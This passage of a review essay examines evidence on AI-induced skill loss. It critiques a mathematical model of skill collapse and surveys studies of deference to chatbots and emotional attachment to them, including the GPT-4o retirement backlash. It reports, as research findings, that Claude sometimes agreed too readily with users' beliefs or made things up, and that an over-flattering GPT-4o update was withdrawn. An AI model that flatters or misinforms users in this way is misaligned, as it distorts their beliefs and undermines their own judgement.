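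The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, or two grade points, which matches the Turkish figure only by coincidence. Surprisingly, the AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

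The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Some people had the AI write everything, handed over more and more of the work, or kept asking it to fix their mistakes. These three patterns had average quiz scores between 24% and 39%. Others asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or got the code first and then worked to understand it. These patterns averaged between 65% and 86%. However, dividing about 26 people among six patterns leaves only about four in each. People also chose their own pattern, so the more curious programmers may have chosen the patterns with higher scores.

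Commercial bias is unlikely to explain the result, since Anthropic, where both researchers worked, sells coding assistants and publicised the finding itself. A bigger concern is that Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish the exercises as fast as they could, then quizzed them straight afterwards. A programmer who needed Trio again the next month might learn it properly then. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The paper doesn't prove that general claim, but it does show that experienced programmers can produce working code with AI and come away knowing less about that code than programmers who took about as long by hand.

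### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a study of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they came back for a longer test and a second essay, again without AI. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and hardly any had looked up the topic in between.

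Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those who couldn't, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, with the other students averaging 50.0%. A lead of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, but the evidence for it is weaker, since a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. Students with AI also broke the rules more often during the first test, which accounts for perhaps a fifth of their lead on that test. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

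About 70% of the students who were allowed AI used it, mostly to have concepts explained. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of these users had worked with the AI, 9% had made it do the work for them, and 27% had done both. The 9% handed in much better essays than the control group in the first session, but had lost the whole advantage a week later. This group was probably fewer than ten people, so the result is weak evidence by itself, but the two experiments that found harm showed the same pattern.

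Time spent working may explain part of the difference between the experiments. Most of the Middlebury students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, they might have stopped early instead. Contractor and Reyes do not think their result implies that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary school students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as everyone else did no worse.

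The kind of knowledge probably matters too. Reading a clear explanation is a good way to learn facts about gene editing, but a poor way to learn to solve equations or find errors in code, because those take practice.

Contractor and Reyes also compare their result with those of 14 other studies, where the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, about the same as theirs after a week. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) So in the typical experiment, AI helps people learn. But many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors or supervise how people use them, so the average may overstate how much students learn from the ordinary chatbots that most of them use at home.

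It is less clear how to get people to use AI well. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards better habits with the same tool, for example by making them take notes. Four of these raised later test scores. In another, written advice stopped some students from pasting their questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not improve.

### Evidence over months and years

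Most of these experiments lasted only hours, too short to show how AI affects skills over a career. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. The lawyers drafted better with AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A law firm that looked only at the average would therefore miss the juniors who were doing worse.

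Yao's study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger had smaller rating gains, by about 6% of the average gain.

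Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among newer entrants to one of these contests, a shift towards the AI pattern was associated with higher team scores. He suggests that people who let AI replace their practice do not qualify, so those who remain used it to practise better.

The study covers years, while the experiments cover days, but its measure is unreliable because good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt. The shift in practice also did not closely match the timing of the AI tools' release. The 6% slowdown is small, and far from the collapse of skill that some people fear.

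Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. According to research by Gaessler and Piezunka that Yao cites, this training raised their ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the benefit going to weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find every move, whereas a coding assistant can replace the programmer. Tom's tool likewise does his work for him. If it checked entries he had drafted himself, he might be learning accounting faster than Ruth did.

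### Surveys and brain recordings

Two studies that people often cite as proof that AI weakens thinking are much less informative. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 conference, summarizes both sympathetically. In the first, Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who handed more of their thinking to technology scored lower on critical thinking. The correlation was strong, at −0.75 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). But as *Cognitive Debt* concedes, a survey at a single point in time cannot show whether relying on technology weakens critical thinking or whether people who dislike thinking hard are keener on AI.

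The second study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while EEG sensors on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity. ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions and had trouble recalling what they had written. When some of them switched to writing unaided, their brains still seemed less engaged.

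Weaker brain activity during a task doesn't show that a person has become less able to do it, just as using your legs less in a lift doesn't show that you can no longer climb the stairs. The result after the switch is more relevant because it concerns people working without AI, but it comes from only part of an already small sample.

Some of the 331 Microsoft software developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), however, said they had learned new skills with AI and taken on work that had been beyond them. They may be right, but people are poor judges of how AI affects their own learning, so surveys can miss or overstate gains. At Middlebury, students with and without AI rated their knowledge of the topic about equally, although those with AI scored higher on the test. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores in the second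 session by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies documented a loss of skill and then tracked its recovery. Budzyń and colleagues ended their study after three months, while the AI was still in use. Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away but found no loss of skill. The accountants who struggled without their asset software did relearn the work, but the evidence comes from only one firm. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to predict that recovery from a severe loss would be extremely slow, but they set some of the model's numbers using the Turkish and Polish studies, neither of which observed any recovery.

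A better study would test people before they start using AI, at intervals while they use it, and about once a week after they lose access, alongside a group who never had it. That would measure how long any loss of skill takes to reverse. The study would also need to report separately on people who once had the skill, like Ruth, and those who never did, like Tom.

The experiments also used chatbots from 2023 to 2025, which answered questions one at a time. At a company where AI now writes all the code, as Narayanan describes, a new programmer may have far less to practise on. The effect on learning could be larger than what Shen and Tamkin saw in 35 minutes. It could also matter less, if programmers learn to direct and check AI instead and that proves to be the more valuable skill.

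People will not miss some of the skills they lose. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". For example, a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and they propose regular practice without it.

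The loss in Shen and Tamkin's experiment is harder to dismiss. They left writing code out of their quiz so that slips in syntax would not distort the scores, and the AI group did worse on skills that people need to supervise AI, such as finding errors. They did not test whether people with lower scores miss more of the AI's mistakes at work, which would be a more important result.

In the three months that Budzyń and colleagues studied in Poland, the AI was off for almost half of the examinations, and even with it on, doctors found adenomas no more often than they used to without it. It therefore matters for patients that doctors had become worse at working alone.

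## A mathematical model of skill loss that feeds on itself

People who get worse at a task have more reason to hand it to AI, and handing it over gives them less practice. If both effects are strong enough, a small loss of skill could keep growing until almost nothing is left. Park and colleagues modeled this idea with two equations and concluded that skill holds up until AI reaches about 85% of full human competence, then collapses almost irreversibly. But the 85% figure depends heavily on how skilled people are at the start, and their equations do not imply that the collapse is nearly irreversible.

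### The two equations

The first equation describes how skill changes over time:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

*H* is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Everything before the minus sign is learning, and everything after it is forgetting.

The general speed of learning is *α*. Park and colleagues assume that people learn only from work they do themselves, so they multiply *α* by (1 − *D*), the share of tasks people don't delegate. The factor (1 − *H*) slows learning as people approach mastery. The factor (*H* + *ε*) speeds it up as people know more, on the grounds that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, lets a person with no skill start learning.

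The rate of forgetting, with constant *β*, is proportional to *H*, because people can only lose what they have, and to *D*, because they forget what they no longer practise.

The simulations use *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03. Suppose Ruth has a capability of 0.8 and gives AI a tenth of her work. In one unit of time she gains 0.0073 from learning and loses 0.0024 by forgetting, so she is still improving. If she gave AI nine tenths of her work, she would gain 0.0008 and lose 0.0216.

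The second equation describes how much people delegate:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*K* is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as *H*. Delegation grows when the AI is better than the person (*K* − *H* is positive) and shrinks when the person is better. *γ* is how strongly people react to this difference. The second half of the equation is social pressure, where *D̄* is the average delegation in the population and *δ* is the strength of the pressure. Both halves contain *D*(1 − *D*), so delegation changes slowly when almost nobody delegates or almost everybody does.

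Social pressure in this equation is never negative. Colleagues who use AI push Ruth towards it, but colleagues who work by hand have no influence on her.

### Two stable states and a threshold

When *K* is below 1, a population that follows these equations can settle in only two states. Either everyone is fully competent and never uses AI (*H* = 1, *D* = 0), or everyone delegates everything and has no skill left (*H* = 0, *D* = 1). A mixed state also exists, but it is unstable, so even a tiny change moves the population toward one of the other two. Once *K* reaches 1, only the dependent state is stable.

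Most workers today are in neither state, because they use AI for a small part of their work. The equations cannot represent such limited use as lasting.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some randomness. When *K* was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.162 when *K* was 0.90 and at 0.045 when *K* was 0.95. They call the steepest point of this fall, near 0.85, the critical threshold. They call the effect the "enrichment paradox", after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

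The people in these simulations all start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. The threshold of 0.85 is just above their starting skill, roughly where AI becomes better than they are. The paper's supplement describes another run that starts at *H* = 0.95 and *D* = 0.02, in which capability stays near 1 for every *K* below 1. A regulator therefore could not simply adopt 0.85 as a safe limit for AI. The simulations also depend on scope, the share of professional tasks that AI can do, which Park and colleagues set at 0.7. Scope appears in neither equation, so nobody could derive the 0.85 from the equations alone.

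### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from complete dependence takes about 1/(*αε*). With *ε* = 0.01, that is 100/*α*, or 2,000 time units in their simulations. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

The first equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop using AI altogether, *D* is 0, the forgetting term disappears and the equation becomes:

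d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)

At *H* = 0 the speed is *αε*, which is indeed very slow, and 1/(*αε*) comes from assuming that it stays that slow. But learning speeds up as soon as people know anything. By *H* = 0.01 it is twice as fast as at the start, and by *H* = 0.5 it is about 25 times as fast. To get the time for the whole climb from 0 to 0.5, we have to add up the time spent at each level:

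*αt* = ∫ d*H* / [(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)] = [1/(1 + *ε*)] × ln[(0.5 + *ε*)/(0.5*ε*)]

With *ε* = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(102), or about 4.62, and dividing by 1.01 gives 4.58. Recovery to half of full competence therefore takes about 4.6/*α*, or 92 time units instead of 2,000.

Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units for *ε* = 0.01. The formula gives almost exactly that value if recovery starts at *H* = 0.01 instead of 0. They do not explain why their two figures differ by a factor of 25.

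People who delegate everything take 4.6/*β*, or about 153 units, to fall from full competence to 0.01, so in this model getting halfway back is faster than the fall. The loss is permanent only if *ε* is 0 and the person's skill is exactly 0. But if *ε* were 0, no beginner could learn anything, so nobody would have had the skill in the first place.

The second equation is mainly what keeps people trapped. People with little skill see that AI is much better than they are, so they keep delegating and get no practice. Even a long break might not free them. Suppose they give up AI for 4.6/*α*, their skill recovers to 0.5, and they then regain access to an AI with a capability of 0.9. The AI is still better than they are, and delegation responds faster than skill in the simulations, so they would probably slide back. To be reasonably safe, they would first have to reach a skill of about 0.9, which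 takes 6.7/*α*.

The model therefore supports the third premise of the wider argument, that people become unwilling to stop, more than the idea that they could not relearn. It also gives a reason to keep teachers, manuals and apprenticeships. Park and colleagues think these could hold *ε* at 0.1 or more, which would roughly halve the recovery time.

### How well the model fits the data

Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from the Turkish school experiment, the Polish colonoscopy study, a study of drivers who use satellite navigation, and a study of airline pilots who use autopilots. For each study, they calculated the *β* that would produce a single loss of skill over a single period. Any loss would have given a perfect fit, so these calculations cannot show that the equation is right. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates have "zero degrees of freedom".

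Some of the estimated losses are also doubtful. The navigation study found a correlation of −0.68 between using GPS and changes in spatial memory. Park and colleagues treat this as a loss of about 30%, although a correlation does not show how much anyone lost. In the aviation study, 38% of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator, and Park and colleagues read this as a 38% fall in average capability. But a failure rate does not show how much ability was lost. If 38 out of 100 experienced drivers failed a new driving test, many might have become only slightly worse at something the examiner marks strictly.

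The pilots' figure implies that it takes about 29 years to lose half of a skill. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a review of 53 studies of unused skills to estimate that losing half of a cognitive skill takes about 48 days. The pilots' estimate is more than 200 times as long, perhaps partly because pilots still get some practice.

The only test of the model with many data points uses PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation accounts for about 95% of the variation with three parameters, while an exponential curve needed 16 because it had to estimate a starting level for each country.

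That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. Its equation also needs a starting level for each country, which none of the three parameters supplies, so these levels presumably come from the data. Counting them as parameters would move the model from best to worst of the three main candidates on the paper's statistical criterion. Much of the 95% may also just reflect that countries with high scores in 2003 still had fairly high scores later.

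A bigger problem is that the paper uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. A pupil with internet access may be copying answers, watching maths lessons or doing neither. The data also end in 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives a more direct measure, reporting that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. But this figure does not distinguish pupils who ask for explanations from those who ask for answers.

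The fit also cannot test the threshold, because Park and colleagues took delegation from the internet figures and left out the second equation, which makes delegation respond to skill. The model cannot produce a trap without that equation.

The latest PISA results give a rough check on the fitted equation, assuming that it measures time in years. Average maths scores in OECD countries fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, according to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The equation allows a fall of less than 6 points in three years, even if pupils delegate everything. Türkiye, one of the 15 countries, gained 9 points, according to Bianet's *Turkey posts significant gains in PISA 2025 while socioeconomic gaps persist*. The equation allows it a gain of less than 8, even if nobody there uses the internet. Both results fall outside the equation's range, which is some evidence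 against the model, but PISA scores have sampling errors, so one round does not refute it.

The PISA fit is also the only place where Park and colleagues estimate the speed of learning from data. At their value of *α*, 0.013, recovery to half of full competence would take about 350 years. But at the same speed, a child who started with no maths would need nearly 400 years to reach the level of an average 15-year-old in 2003. The value describes how slowly national averages drift. We cannot use it to predict how fast people relearn, so it does not support their "centuries".

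### Has AI already crossed the threshold?

To place real AI systems on their scale, Park and colleagues divided each model's score by a human expert's on four tests: a general-knowledge benchmark, a set of short programming problems, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. They capped each ratio at 1 and averaged the four. GPT-3.5 got 0.57 and GPT-4 got 0.86, which would mean AI crossed the threshold in March 2023. The newest model in their table, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, got 0.96.

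These tests are now too easy to separate good models from better ones, and they never measured whether a model could do a lawyer's or a doctor's job. GPT-4's place above the threshold also depends on a single disputed result, its bar exam score. If a later reassessment of that score is right, GPT-4's average drops to 0.83, below the threshold.

Calculators are a harder case for the model. They have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, so *K* is about 1, and the equations imply that people should lose the skill. Park and colleagues reply that calculators are safe because they cover a narrow range of tasks, but this relies on scope, which the equations leave out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Park's equations have no term for learning from a tool, so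 they cannot produce that result or the gains that Contractor and Reyes found at Middlebury.

People might also use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of the model that has two skills. Total capability rose slightly when AI was good at only one of the skills, but people lost both when AI was good at both.

### What 20% practice would preserve

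The simulations do not support one of the most practical predictions drawn from the model, that people could keep most of their skill by doing 20% of their tasks without AI, or one day in a five-day week. With *K* at 0.9, people with no practice rule ended with a capability of 0.159, and those with 20% practice ended with 0.305. That is 92% higher, as Park and colleagues say, but well under half of the starting level of 0.8. People needed 40% practice to end above 0.5, the level that the paper treats as resilient.

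The equation is even less optimistic than the simulations. If delegation stays fixed and we ignore the tiny *ε*, capability settles at:

*H* = 1 − (*β*/*α*) × *D*/(1 − *D*)

A result below zero means that almost all skill disappears. With the paper's values, this happens whenever people delegate more than 62.5% of their work. With 20% practice, people could be delegating 80% of their work, and capability would fall below 0.01. The simulations may give a better result because the scope setting keeps some work out of AI's reach, or because 200 steps are too few for the decline to finish.

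In the formula, the prediction depends on how fast people learn relative to how fast they forget. For 20% practice to preserve half of full competence, they would have to learn about eight times as fast as they forget. In the simulations they learn less than twice as fast, and in the PISA fit about three times as fast. Nobody has measured this ratio for people who use AI at work, and it probably varies widely between tasks. The model also treats all practice as equally useful, but an accountant who did only the simplest entries by hand might still lose the rest of her skill.

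Regular practice may still be a good idea, since more practice preserves more skill in the model, as common sense suggests. But the model doesn't justify choosing 20%.

### Other models disagree about the cliff

Several other models from 2026 start from similar assumptions but reach different conclusions. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) comes closest to Park's conclusions. In its model, there is one stable level of skill if people always delegate the same share of their work. If they delegate more whenever AI seems to do better, there are two, as in Park's model. Which level a person reaches depends on their starting skill and habits, and the boundary between the two outcomes shifts gradually as AI improves. Two people with the same AI could therefore end up at different levels, and the threshold of AI capability would not be the same for everyone.

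Krakauer's model produces a trap without assuming that people need existing skill to learn. He varies the tool's availability from 0 to 1. A well-trained person loses the skill when availability rises above about 0.87 and regains it only when availability drops to about 0.38. Someone who never learned the skill remains without it if availability is above 0.38. So in his model, it would matter a great deal whether Tom learned accounting before or after he got the tool.

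*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds an effect that counters this feedback. Work done with AI tends to look alike, so it loses value as more people use AI, and some go back to working without it. The model has two stable states only if the loss of skill is strong enough to outweigh this effect. Otherwise, people who use AI and people who do not can coexist indefinitely. In this model, people can always recover their skills through practice.

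*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what a whole society knows. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that others draw on. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people readily reduce their own effort in response, that general knowledge can eventually disappear.

Other models have no cliff, or have one only under extra assumptions. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skills downwards. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives a gradual loss of skill from very simple assumptions, but a collapse seems to require that learning gets easier the more people already know. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), human abilities can decline, improve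 or oscillate, depending on the parameters.

So a collapse is possible under several sets of assumptions, which is a reason to look for one. But modellers can get almost any outcome by changing what they assume about how people learn and decide to delegate, and only data can show which assumptions are right.

### Data that would reveal a threshold

Park and colleagues accept that their threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. A company's output figures could not confirm or rule out the threshold. In a model by Caosun and Aral, discussed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), AI raises short-run productivity whether or not workers end up worse off.

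Average test scores could also mislead, because if each person has a different threshold, people's skills could collapse one after another while the average declined smoothly. Researchers who followed individuals might find one group with high skill and another with hardly any, but even that would not prove that a threshold exists. Frigerio and colleagues show that a population can split this way just because some people keep using AI for a long time and others keep working by hand.

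A more informative experiment would randomly assign people AI systems of different strengths and let them choose how much to delegate. If Park and colleagues are right, people should keep their skill when the AI is weaker than they are and lose most of it when the AI is clearly stronger. If skill instead declines smoothly, each improvement in the AI should reduce it a little more. Participants need to choose for themselves because fixing how much they delegate would remove the feedback that creates the threshold.

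Krakauer proposes making a tool gradually more available to the same people and then gradually less. If there is no trap, their skill should return at about the level of availability at which they lost it, but if there is one, availability would have to fall much further before the skill returned.

Measuring how quickly people relearn a skill would test the assumption behind the claim that its loss is nearly irreversible. In Park's equation, people who have lost almost all their skill relearn very slowly at first and then faster and faster, whereas in Krakauer's, people who stop using the tool improve fastest at the start. Weekly tests could distinguish the two patterns, but only in people who have almost no skill left. The Polish doctors' detection rate had fallen far too little to show the difference.

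## Deferring to chatbots and becoming attached to them

Ruth could keep all her accounting skills and still come to depend on AI in ways that a test of those skills would not detect. She might stop trusting her own judgement about whether to report a colleague's suspicious expenses, and do whatever a chatbot recommends. Or she might talk to the chatbot every evening and be miserable if the company behind it changed its personality.

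### Handing over judgement

*Who's in Charge?* examines real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that people are handing over their judgement to it. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot could persuade him that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure him into caring less about it than he really does, or draft a public comment that misstates his position.

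This definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered. Deferring to an adviser is not disempowering in itself either, since a patient who follows a good doctor's advice usually gets what she wants.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential is mild if a user occasionally asks Claude's opinion on a moral question, and severe if she trusts only Claude's moral guidance.

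Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest and apparently sent them unchanged.

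At this rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily. But such low rates are hard to measure. If the model rating the conversations wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless ones as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale. That test is lenient, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

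The researchers also could not see what users did after a conversation, so they could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true figures could well be higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. On the other hand, a user who tells Claude she will send its draft may decide not to, or may show it to a friend first. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, they could not tell whether any of them were becoming more deferential.

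The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. However, the people giving ratings may have changed. As Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of those rated.

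Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This is a problem for companies that use ratings to train their models, because users cannot mark down a harm they did not notice. So far the effect on training may be small. When the researchers tested a system that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer, it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

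### Coming to need a chatbot's company

Attachment to a chatbot counts as dependence if a person can no longer get enough comfort or company without it. *Who's in Charge?* examined 3,850 conversations with Claude that showed moderate or severe signs of dependency, and in about a quarter of them the user had no other support or had rejected it. But these users may have turned to Claude because they were already alone.

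Experiments can help separate cause from effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

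These differences had little effect. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people using either voice scored roughly 0.1 points lower than people using text, after adjusting for time spent. Surprisingly, people assigned personal topics scored slightly lower than those who could talk about anything, but were also slightly lonelier.

The study's better-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to it more. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed an early increase. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether using one at all made people more dependent. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes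 a day, so we can learn little from the study about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the inner workings of an open-weight model to produce five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people with a warmer version felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future, while their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with a colder one.

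Psychologists associate addiction with wanting something more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have shown the pattern if everyone's answers had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

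*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of what the OpenAI and MIT study lacked. The experiment randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Their working hours did not change noticeably, but the study did not measure how much work they got done.

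Two weeks after the break ended, this group was still less lonely and reported using AI less than the other group. But the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use. The effect on loneliness is also uncertain because 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished the study kept to the ban, so evidently many regular users can go two weeks without AI. But Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give it up for $40 a week. That probably excluded the most dependent users, like the South Korean undergraduate who would not have joined a similar study in a week when she had coding to do.

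Evidence on companion apps is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion felt better than those who were not assigned one. It also cites a study in which texting a chatbot every day relieved loneliness less than texting another person. A chatbot may therefore help someone who would otherwise have no company, though less than a friend would.

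### How attachment delayed the removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Many protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts from the first days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages don't measure how ChatGPT users in general felt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the protest within days by saying that the company would bring GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

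*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Some users were therefore defending GPT-4o for qualities that worried OpenAI. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem in itself, because attached users may fight a model's removal.

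OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had led it to improve the personality of newer models and let people adjust how warm those models are. The 0.1% may understate how many people were attached to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT for free. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions before the deadline.

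Eight months later, campaigners were still asking OpenAI to release the model's trained parameters, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

Attachment thus delayed but did not prevent the removal, which came about six months later than it otherwise would have, and it influenced the models that followed. This modestly supports the wider argument's third premise, that people in charge become unwilling to stop AI. OpenAI could wait, and it had a replacement to offer. A government that had to withdraw a dangerous model overnight might have neither advantage, and would face the same protests.

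Suddenly removing an AI companion can also distress its users. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied Reddit communities around 19 occasions when companies withdrew or changed an AI companion. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. Expressions of suicidal thoughts rose by a similar amount, though that estimate is also compatible with no change. Loneliness increased more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or temporary access to the previous version. The researchers mostly chose changes with known user complaints, so the average change probably causes less distress. Still, their results suggest that companies could make a necessary removal less painful by preparing such help.

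### Whether individual deference adds up

*Who's in Charge?* suggests how individual deference could contribute to gradual disempowerment. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it. If they also defer to its judgement, a growing amount of important work could reflect values that none of them hold. Shared models could make this worse, because a slight bias in one chatbot pushes all the managers who consult it in the same direction, whereas many mistakes would cancel out if they consulted different advisers.

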